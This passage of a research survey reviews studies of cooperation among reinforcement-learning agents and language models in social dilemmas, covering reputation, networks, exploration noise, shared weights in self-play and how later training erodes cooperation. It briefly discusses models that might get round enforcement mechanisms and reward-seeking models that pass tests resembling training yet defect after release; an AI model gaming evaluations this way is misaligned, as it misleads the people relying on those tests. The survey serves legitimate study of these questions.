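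However, giving agents more information does not always increase cooperation. Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, let 32 agents choose partners and varied what they could see about each other. When agents saw only past actions, mutual cooperation became common whether they saw the last 1, 5 or 10. When they saw only the last action and a number identifying each agent, fewer than 30% of games ended in mutual cooperation.

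The researchers think this happens because identities make exploitation easier to learn than defence. A defector only needs to learn which agent to exploit, while a popular cooperator meets many agents and has to learn to retaliate against each defector separately. When agents had records of five or ten actions, they relied less on identities, and mutual cooperation rose above 50%.

Without identities, longer records also had the drawback of slowing the spread of cooperation, because defectors could tell unconditional cooperators from agents that would retaliate. These results are compatible with those of Leung and colleagues, in whose study observers spread information about conduct through the population. Behaviour learned towards one numbered agent does not transfer to others in the same way.

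### Networks that limit who meets whom

Limiting each agent to a few neighbours makes repeated meetings more likely, even without partner choice. Son and colleagues also trained agents that met randomly chosen neighbours in a fixed network and saw only their partner's last action. The benefit of cooperating was five times the payoff the cooperator gave up. When more than 20% of possible links were present (about six neighbours per agent), all agents ended up defecting in most random networks.

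Some researchers argue that having more neighbours works like a lower discount factor. An agent that often changes partners is less likely to meet the same strategy again, so its current action has less predictable consequences.

The number of neighbours can't be the whole explanation. In another set of networks, the researchers kept the average at four links per agent but replaced some local links with random shortcuts. More shortcuts led to more defection. Son and colleagues suggest that defection spreads faster when there are fewer steps between agents. But shortcuts could spread cooperation too, so this explanation works only if defection spreads more easily than cooperation.

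### Repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts compared

Tewolde and colleagues used their CoopEval benchmark to compare several ways of supporting cooperation. They tested six models without training them: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models were again told to maximise their own points.

The models played four games. Besides the prisoner's dilemma and the three-player public goods game, there were:

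- **The trust game:** One player decides whether to invest while the other decides whether to share the returns. Both earn 10 if they cooperate, but the second player earns 20 by keeping the returns from an investment, leaving the first with nothing.
- **The traveller's dilemma:** Each player names a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, but the player who named it gains a further $2 and the other loses $2. Players can therefore gain by undercutting each other until both name $2.

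The researchers added four kinds of mechanism to these games. Under repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round, and they saw the last three rounds. Reputation used the same settings, but partners changed every round. In one version, a model saw its partner's recent games. In the other, it also saw the earlier games of that partner's partners, which could help it tell punishment from selfishness.

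Mediation lets players hand their decision to a third party, the mediator, whose plan is public. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the mediator could cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. If one player delegates, the other earns 2 by also delegating but only 1 by defecting. Delegating is never worse than defecting directly, because the mediator defects for a player whose partner does not delegate.

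Contracts attach payments to actions. Suppose a player who defects against a cooperator must pay the cooperator 2 points. The defector then ends up with 1 point instead of 3, and the cooperator with 2 instead of 0. This makes cooperating the better action whatever the partner does.

The models designed the mediators and contracts themselves, then voted on the proposals. The table gives average payoffs, from 0 for universal defection to 1 for universal cooperation, before and after a thousand steps of replicator dynamics:

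| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection on payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's games only | 0.32 | Not measured |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' games | 0.23 | Not measured |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four kinds of mechanism can support full cooperation between self-interested players, provided that repeated games and games with reputation are likely enough to continue. However, it remains an equilibrium for every player to defect.

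#### Why cooperation fell when partners changed

Replacing a lasting partner with changing ones roughly halved the average payoff, even though the models could see their partners' records. The settings should have allowed cooperation, since c/b in the prisoner's dilemma was 1/2 and the chance of another round was 80%.

The models cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the last round than with agents that had no record. They defected against last-round defectors 80–100% of the time. Agents therefore gained little from a good record and had difficulty recovering from a bad one. Reciprocity sometimes appeared in the models' reasoning under repetition, but not under reputation.

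The extra information about earlier partners did not help, although the difference between the two versions was small compared with the uncertainty. In further tests of reputation in the prisoner's dilemma, the models cooperated more when records were shorter and when the chance of continuing was lower. The effect of a lower chance of continuing is the opposite of what the condition γq > c/b predicts, which suggests that the models were not calculating the value of a good record.

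RepuNet produced much more cooperation than either reputation system in CoopEval. One likely reason is that RepuNet agents could leave bad partners, while CoopEval assigned partners at random. RepuNet also gave some agents cooperative goals and asked all of them to write explicit judgements. Adding partner choice to CoopEval while keeping its selfish instructions would show how much of the difference partner choice explains.

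#### Why selection increased cooperation

Without a mechanism, selection removed the more cooperative models, such as GPT-4o. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it favoured models that cooperated with other cooperators, because these earned more. The researchers could not run the same test for reputation because partners changed every round, so there was no fixed table of what each model earned against every other model.

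Selection here changed how common each model was, but it did not change any model's weights or produce new strategies. The results therefore show that cooperative models can outcompete the less cooperative ones in this set. They do not show whether a model trained on the same payoffs would remain cooperative or find a way around the mechanism.

Mediation and contracts started from different levels mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to a mediator, even when a good one was available. Contracts were easier for these models to use because one well-designed proposal was often enough for the whole group, and the models almost always accepted the winning contract.

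Contracts can also distribute the benefits unevenly. The two Gemini versions earned 1.06 and 1.14 on average, more than they would have earned under universal cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 0.56. Mediation and contracts also need someone to enforce them. Repetition reached almost the same level after selection without enforcement, but only because the same agents kept meeting.

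## Exploration noise, batch size and shared weights in self-play

Reputation, contracts and partner choice change the payoff for cooperating. Other training settings leave the payoffs alone but change what agents learn about them, such as how often agents explore, how many games they average over before an update, and whether several agents share the same weights.

### Cooperation that comes from too little exploration

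Q-learners can stay cooperative in the one-shot donation game if their exploration rate ε is below 1 − √(c/b), or about 0.42 with benefit b = 3 and cost c = 1. Geng and colleagues call this state a pseudo-equilibrium because the value estimates for the two actions are equal and agents keep switching between them.

It arises because a Q-learner updates only the estimate for the action it has just taken. Suppose that ε is 0.1, so each agent takes its less preferred action in 5% of rounds. While both agents prefer cooperation, cooperating earns 1.85 on average and defecting earns 2.85. While both prefer defection, cooperating earns −0.85 and defecting earns 0.15. If γ is 0, the equations from Geng and colleagues put both estimates at about 1.85 in the pseudo-equilibrium. The table gives the average change in each estimate per round at that point, as a multiple of the learning rate:

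| Both agents currently prefer | Estimate for cooperating | Estimate for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | +0.004 | +0.05 |
| Defection | −0.13 | −1.61 |

While both agents cooperate, each occasionally tries defecting and profits from it, so the estimate for defecting slowly rises until it exceeds the estimate for cooperating. Both agents then switch to defection. Each now mostly meets a defector, so the estimate for defecting drops quickly. The estimate for cooperating falls much more slowly because the agents rarely test it, so cooperation soon looks better again. With these numbers, the agents prefer cooperation about 97% of the time.

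In effect, each agent compares cooperating with a cooperator to defecting against a defector, when it should compare both actions against the same partner. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) call this link between the agents' errors spontaneous coupling. They found it in simulated Q-learners that explored independently and had no memory of earlier rounds, so retaliation cannot explain the cooperation.

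More exploration makes an agent's estimates for cooperating and defecting change at similar speeds, which stops cooperation from regaining the lead. At ε = 0.1, an agent takes its preferred action 19 times as often as the other one, but at ε = 0.5 only three times as often. At the higher rate, once both estimates have fallen below 1.25, mutual defection lowers the estimate for cooperating faster than the estimate for defecting.

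A more direct remedy is to tell the agent what the other action would have earned, so that it can update both estimates after every round. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that agents which update all their estimates at the same speed never settle on an action that earns less than another whatever the others do. In the donation game, cooperating earns c less than defecting in every round, so the estimates end up c apart and the agents defect. Designers can use this method to check whether cooperation in a one-shot game comes from biased estimates.

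Raising the exploration rate is a less reliable check because it can also destroy cooperation that is in the agents' interest. In the repeated donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, the formula from Geng and colleagues implies that Win-Stay, Lose-Shift is not an equilibrium at any γ when ε exceeds about 23%.

Exploration can also start cooperation without sustaining it. *Learned Collusion* (2023) describes Q-learners that left defection more easily when they explored heavily. Their cooperation did not last long because they repeatedly went through phases in which one or both defected. These phases lowered their Q-value estimates until they were stuck in defection again.

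### How batch size affects the noise

A batch is the set of interactions that an agent averages over before it updates. The noise in the update shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so quadrupling the batch halves the noise.

The noise is not equal for all actions. Geng and colleagues show that the variance of an update to one estimate is roughly

α²v/(Bπ),

where α is the learning rate, B the batch size, v the variance of the sampled returns and π the share of interactions in which the agent took that action. In the one-shot donation game, v is the same for both actions. At ε = 0.1, an agent takes one action in 95% of rounds and the other in 5%, so updates to the rarer action's estimate vary about 4.4 times as much. Most of the noise therefore concerns the action that the agent has nearly given up.

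A run of unusual batches can push an estimate far enough that another action looks better. The Q-learners of Geng and colleagues, which used batches of 64, left mutual defection this way. Agents on networks learned to cooperate sooner when they had fewer neighbours, probably because they collected fewer interactions between updates, which made their updates noisier.

Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, measured how much sampling noise contributes to cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They first calculated how agents would learn without this noise, as if the batch were infinitely large. Even with favourable settings, only 40–50% of random starting points led to Win-Stay, Lose-Shift. When they simulated agents with batches of 2,048 and 4,096 rounds, the share rose to more than 80%. The numbers of runs in Grim Trigger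 and constant defection rose at first and later fell, which suggests that noise moved agents out of these two equilibria more easily than out of Win-Stay, Lose-Shift.

Barfuss and Meylahn found no consistent effect of batch size across the learning and exploration rates they tried. An exploration rate of 30% led to little cooperation, while a very low rate made learning slow. They also suggest that the Q-learners of Sandholm and Crites, which had difficulty cooperating with each other, trained for too short a time and explored too little.

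### Which equilibrium the noise favours

Small batches make it easier for agents to leave any equilibrium, including a cooperative one. Geng and colleagues calculate whether agents move more often from cooperation to defection or the other way in the Stag Hunt, a two-player game with the payoff ordering R > T > P > S. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, each player's best response is to match the other's action, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both strict equilibria, even in a single round.

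An action is risk-dominant if it earns more on average against a partner that is equally likely to cooperate or defect. Cooperation is therefore risk-dominant if R + S > T + P.

The calculation covers a Q-learner that plays against a copy of its current policy. For large batches and rare exploration, the rates at which it leaves each equilibrium are approximately proportional to

leaving cooperation: exp[−(B/α) × ((R − T)/(T − P))²]

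leaving defection: exp[−(B/α) × ((P − S)/(R − S))²].

The table gives the squared terms for three games. A larger number means that the agent leaves that equilibrium less often.

| R, T, P, S | Risk-dominant action | Leaving cooperation | Leaving defection | Noise favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1, 0 | Cooperate | 4 | 0.06 | Cooperation |
| 5, 4, 3, 1 | Defect | 1 | 0.25 | Cooperation |
| 7, 6, 3, 0 | Defect | 0.11 | 0.18 | Defection |

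Geng and colleagues simulated the game in the top row, starting from defection, and found that smaller batches led to cooperation sooner. According to the formula, raising B/α from 100 to 200 in this game makes leaving defection roughly 500 times rarer. Halving the learning rate has the same effect as doubling the batch size.

In this model, noise always favours cooperation when cooperation is risk-dominant, and it can do so even when defection is risk-dominant, as in the game in the middle row. Risk dominance compares only what an agent loses by switching alone, which is R − T under mutual cooperation and P − S under mutual defection, but the amount of noise also matters. When both agents defect, most of the noise comes from their rare attempts to cooperate, which earn R or S depending on the partner. When both cooperate, it comes mostly from rare defections, which earn T or P. In a Stag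 Hunt, the gap between R and S is always larger than the gap between T and P, so agents that defect have noisier estimates and leave mutual defection more easily than cooperating agents leave mutual cooperation.

Noise helps agents escape defection early in training, but it can disrupt cooperation once they reach it. One could start with small batches and enlarge them later to reduce the noise, but neither team tested this.

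### When one set of weights plays both seats

Self-play often uses the same weights for both players, so every update changes both at once. If both players cooperate with the same probability p, each earns (b − c)p, which rises with p. Sharing weights may therefore seem enough to lead to cooperation.

An ordinary policy-gradient update does not follow that slope. Write p₁ and p₂ for the probabilities of cooperating in the two seats, although the same weights determine both. The expected rewards are

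seat 1: bp₂ − cp₁

seat 2: bp₁ − cp₂.

The update credits each move with the reward for its own seat, so each seat's gradient is −c, as it is for two independent learners. In self-play, both changes go into the same weights, so each game lowers p twice.

If the code credits both seats with the total reward, (b − c)(p₁ + p₂), the gradient is b − c for each seat. The table shows this for b = 3 and c = 1, along with a third way of assigning credit:

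| Reward credited to each move | Gradient from seat 1 | Gradient from seat 2 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seat's own reward | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| The total of both rewards | +2 | +2 | +4 |
| Seat 1's reward for both seats | −1 | +3 | +2 |

The bottom row could arise by accident if the code treats the whole game as one transcript and scores it by the first player's result. Whether self-play teaches cooperation can therefore depend on a coding detail unrelated to the game. Because crediting the total is a shared reward, the trained model may also keep cooperating with outsiders that exploit it, as described earlier.

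Self-play agents trained only on their own rewards can still learn to cooperate in a repeated game, where an agent's copy can react to its earlier moves. The Q-learners studied by Bertrand and colleagues shared one table and learned Win-Stay, Lose-Shift without any credit for each other's rewards. But being able to react is not enough. The language models that Piche and colleagues trained with plain GRPO became greedy in repeated games, even though the same weights often played both sides.

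#### When the copies' moves are linked

The gradient of −c depends on the copies choosing independently once the weights are fixed. Suppose instead that they use the same random draw with probability s, and then always make the same move. Cooperating now raises the chance that the copy cooperates by s, so the average gain from cooperating is

sb − c.

With b = 3 and c = 1, the update favours cooperation if s is above 1/3. The agent doesn't need to know that it faces a copy, because the rewards already reflect the link. Spontaneous coupling works similarly, except that the link arises because both agents' estimates change at about the same time.

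Scoring a single output in both seats is the extreme case, where s is 1. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) analyses this for GRPO in zero-sum games, where an output that earns r in one seat earns −r in the other. If both scores enter the same comparison group, their effects on the model cancel and it learns nothing about the game. In a donation game, a cooperative output would earn b − c in each seat and a defecting one would earn nothing, so the same procedure would teach cooperation.

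### Nine hundred agents with one network

*How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Weng and Lee, 2026) studied exploration and shared weights together. It placed 900 agents on a square grid, where each played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours at every step. Each agent saw only its own last move and those of its neighbours. All agents used and trained the same small neural network, which estimated the value of each action. Each agent's reward was its own average payoff.

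Each agent received 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. A lone defector received 1 + D and its partner −D, so this is a donation game with c = D and b = 1 + D. The researchers call D the harshness of the payoffs and varied it from 0.10 to 0.40, which raised c/b from 0.09 to 0.29.

The agents explored by choosing actions with probabilities based on each action's estimated value. The temperature, which controlled how random these choices were, fell over 95,000 training steps. The researchers then stopped all learning and measured cooperation for another 5,000 steps, averaging over 30 runs.

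Cooperation fell steadily as either the early temperature or D increased. With more exploration, the agents sustained cooperation only at lower values of D. The decline with exploration is well supported for this kind of system, since it also appeared in populations of up to 2,500 agents, with larger networks, and with other optimisers and discount factors.

Results were nearly the same when each agent had four randomly chosen neighbours instead of its neighbours on the grid. On small-world networks, which mix local links with long-range shortcuts, cooperation was low at every level of exploration. (The paper's abstract reports this result for random networks instead.) Son and colleagues explained a similar result by proposing that defection spreads faster over short paths, but that doesn't fit well here, because random networks have short paths too.

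#### Two partial repairs

In one variant, Weng and Lee randomly divided the agents into ten groups of 90, each with its own network. Increasing exploration again lowered the highest D at which cooperation survived, but this limit partly recovered at high exploration.

This comparison needs care because the researchers used different thresholds for whether cooperation "survived". They required a cooperation rate of 55% with one network but only 15% with ten, since the grouped agents cooperated much less to begin with. Splitting the network therefore made cooperation less sensitive to exploration but did not increase the overall cooperation rate.

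In another variant, the agents kept a single network but received extra inputs. Adding the current temperature helped a little at low and moderate exploration but hurt at high exploration. Adding a measure of training progress helped considerably, but only in a narrow range. With both inputs, cooperation remained stable and even rose slightly as exploration increased.

#### Is the network's representation to blame?

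Weng and Lee attribute the failure to the representation, the features that the shared network computes from its input. They argue that one network cannot keep cooperative and defecting behaviour apart when it learns from 900 agents whose experiences conflict. As evidence, they report that exploration shrank the difference between the two actions' estimated values, and that the network's internal activity for cooperative choices became sparse and diffuse.

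Limited network capacity is an unlikely explanation for the collapse. Each agent sees five moves, each either cooperation or defection, so there are 32 possible observations and 64 values to learn. A network with 96 hidden units can store that many values, and larger networks collapsed as well.

The extra signals help, which suggests that the problem is missing information instead. Four cooperating neighbours may mean something different early in training, when many moves are random, than later. An agent that cannot tell these stages apart has to average over them. A plain table of values would have the same problem, even though it has no learned features to become entangled.

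Exploration also reduces cooperation among agents that use no neural network. Barfuss and Meylahn found little cooperation between two agents with separate tables at 30% exploration. Bertrand and colleagues show that more exploration makes it harder for Win-Stay, Lose-Shift to be an equilibrium. Weng and Lee argue that incentives can't explain the collapse of cooperation in their study because it occurs at fixed payoffs. But exploration can change incentives even when payoffs are fixed, because a neighbour that often moves at random is less likely to reward cooperation.

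That argument is limited because the temperature falls during training, so the incentives near the end may be similar in all runs. But the early noise could still decide the outcome. Agents that learn to defect while moves are mostly random may keep defecting afterwards, because mutual defection remains an equilibrium.

Measurements inside the network do not settle the question either. At intermediate exploration, its internal activity scored higher for how clearly it falls into two clusters, while cooperation was already declining. The smaller difference in estimated values could be a result of the agents' changed behaviour rather than its cause. Weng and Lee also report a test with exploration switched off, but they describe it as using a temperature of 1, which in their formula makes choices more random than the 0.1 used in the main evaluation.

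All of this evidence comes from one learning method and one family of donation games, and it includes no comparison with fully independent agents. Because there are only 64 values, a decisive experiment would take little compute. One could replace the network with a single shared table, and then with 900 separate tables. If cooperation still collapses with separate tables, neither the network nor the sharing is necessary for the failure. If it collapses only with the shared table, the cause is the pooling of experience. If both kinds of table sustain cooperation where the network does not, that would strongly support Weng and Lee's explanation.

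## What further training does to cooperative language models

Developers rarely stop training a language model once it cooperates. A later stage may teach it mathematics, longer reasoning or the use of tools, and after release it will meet agents that played no part in its training. Three changes could undo its cooperation:

- **Training that rewards defection.** The model plays more social dilemmas, and its reward is now only its own payoff from a single round.
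- **Training on unrelated tasks.** The new rewards have nothing to do with cooperation, but the updates change weights that cooperation depends on.
- **New partners or payoffs.** The weights stay the same, but the model behaves differently in the new situation.

Researchers have tested what happens when training rewards defection. GRPO self-play turned initially cooperative models greedy, although nobody had deliberately trained them to cooperate. Researchers have also run many tests with new partners and payoffs. But a dedicated literature search in December 2026 found no study that trains a language model to cooperate, fine-tunes it on something unrelated and then measures its cooperation again. The evidence on how unrelated fine-tuning affects learned cooperation comes from comparisons between models and from related experiments.

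### Why unrelated training could matter

Suppose a model cooperates with probability x in some situation. Its log-odds of cooperating are ℓ = ln[x/(1 − x)], which is 0 when x is 50% and about 4.6 when x is 99%. A training step moves the weights by αg, where α is the learning rate and g is the direction that raises the reward on the new task. For a small step, the log-odds change by about

α ∇ℓ · g,

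where ∇ℓ is the direction in weight space that raises ℓ fastest.

If the new task is a one-round donation game scored on the model's own payoff, g points towards defection and the product is negative. If the new task is mathematics, the reward does not determine the product's sign. The product may be close to zero, but it could also be negative or positive if the model uses some of the same weights for mathematics and cooperation. We therefore can't determine from theory alone whether training on mathematics erodes cooperation.

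Early damage can again be hard to see when a model cooperates almost all the time. If a model starts at 99% cooperation and its log-odds of cooperating fall by 2.3, it still cooperates 91% of the time, but a further fall of 2.3 reduces this to 50%.

### Reasoning models that free-ride

The best-studied example of seemingly unrelated training that may harm cooperation is the training that produces reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared four reasoning models with counterparts that answer directly. Its public goods game doubled contributions and split them equally among four players, so a player who contributed 100 points got back only 50 from its own contribution. The prompt set no goal and described future interaction as uncertain.

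The table gives the share of 100 trials in which each model cooperated, without and then with reasoning:

| Models compared | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95%, 16% | 96%, 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96%, 3% | 100%, 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3%, 0% | 23%, 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off and on | 100%, 96% | 99%, 93% |

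GPT-4o and o1 may differ in much more than reasoning training, so the dramatic results in the first two rows may not be due to that training alone. Li and Shirado assume that the models in each family share data and algorithms because their release dates are close. DeepSeek-V3 mostly defected without any reasoning. The Claude comparison comes closest to holding the model fixed, and it showed a small drop in cooperation.

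Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o reason for longer in the public goods game. Its cooperation fell from 96% to 33% when it worked through fifteen steps, and asking it to reconsider its first answer had a similar effect. Because the weights did not change, this is causal evidence about reasoning but isn't evidence about training. The steps may also have introduced a selfish goal, since GPT-4o wrote them itself and one of its lists ended with a reminder to ensure self-interest.

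*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in a longer game. Seven agents played fifteen rounds and received 20 tokens in each. They could join a group whose members could reward and punish one another, or a group whose members could not. Agents based on four non-reasoning models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average and never free-rode, defined as contributing 5 tokens or fewer. Agents based on o1-mini contributed 5.4 tokens on average and free-rode in 69% of their decisions.

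The results for o3-mini give little support to a simple rule that more reasoning means less cooperation. The model's average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at low reasoning effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. But 30% of its decisions at high effort were free-riding, compared with 7% at low and none at medium. The high-effort figures come from a single run, so the pattern may not hold up.

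The gap between reasoning and non-reasoning models may also have closed since then. Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models defect in one-shot dilemmas with or without reasoning, although they prompted the models to maximise their own points.

High contributions do not always indicate a sound cooperative strategy. Llama 3.3 70B contributed more than any other model that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested, but *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that it cooperated more after a partner defected than after a partner cooperated. Any partner that learned this could exploit it by defecting. Later training that removed this habit might reduce measured cooperation while making the model safer to deploy.

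A better comparison uses successive checkpoints of a single model. *CoopShift* (2026) does this with base models, versions fine-tuned on example answers, and fully aligned versions from the same lineage. It reports that post-training amplifies the "memory curse", in which models cooperate less when given more of the game's history. It also gives the two later versions identical records of past play, which separates how a model reacts to a given history from the history its own moves create.

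Among the studies here, *CoopShift* comes closest to comparing cooperation before and after further training. But its base models had not been deliberately trained to cooperate, so it can't show whether further training undoes such training. Each released stage also changes many things at once.

### Fine-tuning on moral rewards

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, used reinforcement learning to fine-tune a small language model in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They replaced the game's payoffs with rewards based on two moral theories. The deontological reward penalises the model for defecting against a partner that has just cooperated. The utilitarian reward is the sum of both players' payoffs.

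One experiment tested whether a model can unlearn selfish play by training it first on its own payoffs and then on a moral reward. The model gave up the selfish strategy, and some of the moral strategies carried over to two-player games it had not trained on.

The unlearning result shows that a later reward can overwrite an earlier way of playing. This is encouraging for a developer who starts with a selfish model, but nothing in the method prevents it from making a cooperative model selfish. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes a pipeline that computes the best moves for either a purely self-interested agent or a moral one, and then fine-tunes GPT-4o to copy them. A developer can train for selfishness just by changing the utility function.

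Neither of Tennant and colleagues' moral rewards directly rewards retaliation. An agent that always cooperates never incurs the deontological penalty and maximises the two players' total payoff in each round. The utilitarian reward is the same summed reward that left language models open to exploitation by greedy partners. A model could therefore score well on both rewards and still fail an invasion test.

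*Pedagogical Games* reports that moral fine-tuning on purely numerical games, with no moral language, reduced a model's harmful actions by up to 35% in interactive environments unrelated to the games. The reduction occurred only with repeated public goods games, not with reciprocity games between pairs, and the games had to match the model's ability. Training on cooperation can therefore affect unrelated behaviour. This makes it more plausible that unrelated training can affect cooperation, but doesn't demonstrate it.

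Developers also need to know whether cooperation training damages other skills. *You Only Align Once* (2026) tested this with the language model Qwen3-14B. After the model was fine-tuned on cooperative behaviour, its score changed by one problem on a set of 1,319 mathematics problems and stayed the same on 164 programming problems. But the fine-tuned model solved 13 programming problems that the original had missed, and missed 13 that the original had solved. An unchanged cooperation rate could likewise hide changes in individual decisions.

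### Cooperation that depends on a word

If a model's cooperation depends on a narrow internal feature, a small change to the model could remove that cooperation. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, found evidence of such a feature. They had four models play 50-round prisoner's dilemmas against copies of themselves, and told each to maximise its own total payoff. When asked only for a move, without reasoning, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B cooperated in every round, while Llama-3-8B defected in almost every round.

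The researchers then used a logit lens, which estimates from each layer's activity what the model would answer if it stopped there. Llama-3-8B favoured defection through the first 24 of its 32 layers. Its probability of cooperating then rose to 95%, but the last layer lowered it to 39%. Llama-3-70B showed the same late rise, but its final probability was still 82%. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos call the late rise a cooperative override.

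Fixing the strength of one internal direction at one layer of Llama-3-8B moved the model's probability of cooperating from 0% to 93%. But extracting the direction again from new prompts consistently produced a different one, and fixing the new direction's strength had hardly any effect, which weakens the idea of a single "cooperation direction".

The override depended on the words "Cooperate" and "Defect". When the researchers renamed the actions "Circle" and "Square", cooperation in the three larger models fell from nearly 100% to between 36% and 52%. In six randomly generated dilemmas with the neutral names, it ranged from 0% to 39%. These models were apparently responding much more to vocabulary than to payoffs. A developer could lose this kind of cooperation without further training, by describing the same dilemma in different words.

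The study also includes a small comparison of Llama-3-8B before and after instruction tuning. The base version already showed the override, which peaked near 99% and was not reversed by any later layer. Instruction tuning therefore seems to have restrained this model's cooperative tendency, not created it. But the comparison covers only one model, and it used an older set of prompts and relied on internal readouts instead of actual games.

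Some of the lost cooperation may not have been worth keeping. The newer prompts described between 5 and 24 rounds of mutual defection. If the older prompts did too, the base model would have kept cooperating with a partner that never cooperated.

Later fine-tuning could conceivably disturb the override by accident, because the override strongly affects the decision. This is speculation, since Lekeas and Stamatopoulos did not fine-tune any model.

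### How one partner changes the others

When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos paired different models, every pair of larger models cooperated in all 50 rounds, but every pair that included Llama-3-8B collapsed into defection. Their figures imply that the larger model in these pairs cooperated in no more than about three rounds on average. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos describe the effect as contagious.

The larger models stopped cooperating with a partner that almost never cooperated, which is what a reciprocal agent should do, since each further attempt would have earned them 0 instead of 1. "Contagious" may therefore be too strong a word for the collapse. It would be more worrying if the larger models went on to defect against cooperative partners afterwards, but the experiment can't show whether they would because each game had only two players.

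Cooperation is harder to sustain in groups, since an agent can't withhold its contribution from the defectors alone. Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1 together in groups of four for ten rounds. In groups with two of each, cooperation fell from about 58% to below 50%. o1 became more cooperative, but GPT-4o's cooperation fell by more. o1 earned more than GPT-4o within mixed groups, but groups of only GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, compared with 740 for groups of only o1.

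Cooperative agents can also lead other agents to cooperate more. *You Only Align Once* placed fine-tuned cooperators in a public goods game with unmodified agents. The unmodified agents' average contribution rose from 58.5 with no cooperators to 73.4 with four. The first cooperator added 7.3 to that average, and the fourth added only 1.6.

### Unfamiliar partners and situations

The Concordia contest at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference tested how well cooperative agents cope with new partners. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Twenty-five teams submitted agents, all based on the model Gemma 2 9B. The teams wrote only the surrounding program, which handled tasks such as memory and planning, and did not train the model.

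The agents haggled over prices, decided whether to join a strike, negotiated an alliance between villages, agreed on a pub to visit and played social dilemmas in a reality show. The teams developed their agents on public scenarios. The organisers then tested the agents on 14 new scenarios with partners the teams had not seen.

Two arrangements tested different kinds of robustness. In resident scenarios, a few other agents joined a majority made up of copies of the submitted agent, which resembles an invasion test if the newcomers are selfish. In visitor scenarios, a single submitted agent joined an existing population and had to recognise and adapt to its norm.

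The average agent scored 0.43 on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest). Only five agents clearly outperformed a simple baseline designed to act rationally. Scores were typically ten to twenty percentage points lower in scenarios that required skills such as persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour.

Several teams reported much higher scores on the public scenarios than on the new ones. This suggests that they had fitted their agents to the public scenarios, although the new ones may also have been harder. Gemma 2 9B is a small model by current standards, so the absolute scores are weak evidence about today's best agents. The gap between public and new scenarios is more relevant, because a developer who trains cooperation on a fixed set of games could easily create the same gap.

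### What other training research suggests

Several studies of how training carries over do not measure cooperation after a later training stage. Applying them to that question is inference.

The most hopeful result comes from very small agents. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, then trained many of them to reach a different object. They then tested the agents' preferences by letting them choose between pairs of objects. Agents still valued features of the first object, even when those features were irrelevant in the second stage. If the two training objects shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for it, and the agent valued the new feature less than it otherwise would have. Reversing the order of the two stages could change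 the final preferences considerably.

By analogy, a language model's cooperative tendency might survive later training that never penalises it, and cooperation training might work better before other training stages than after them. But these agents were small image-processing networks trained in only two stages, so language models may behave differently.

The content of the cooperation training may also matter. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training a model to explain when and why to cooperate might therefore last better than training it on the right moves in a prisoner's dilemma. *Pedagogical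 Games* fits this only partly, because training on numbers alone did carry over from some of its games.

More variety in training may not be enough to preserve cooperation. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026) presents a mathematical framework for why traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. A reward-seeking model would cooperate where it expects cooperation to score well and defect elsewhere. It could pass every test that resembles its cooperation training and still defect after release. The prediction is about training in general, and nobody seems to have tested it on cooperation.

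Lessons from earlier games can also lower agents' earnings without any change in the weights. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, had agents play a series of short dilemmas before a longer public goods game with punishment. After each game, another model summarised the lessons from it and added them to the agents' prompts. These agents earned 27.4% less in the final game than agents that played only that game.

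Replacing the lessons with neutral advice raised payoffs above those of the control group, so the written lessons, not the earlier games, caused the loss. Many agents cited the lessons as a reason to expect betrayal. But the reported cooperation rate was zero with either kind of advice, so the higher payoffs may not reflect more cooperation. If developers use such summaries as training data, models could retain lessons that would otherwise be temporary.

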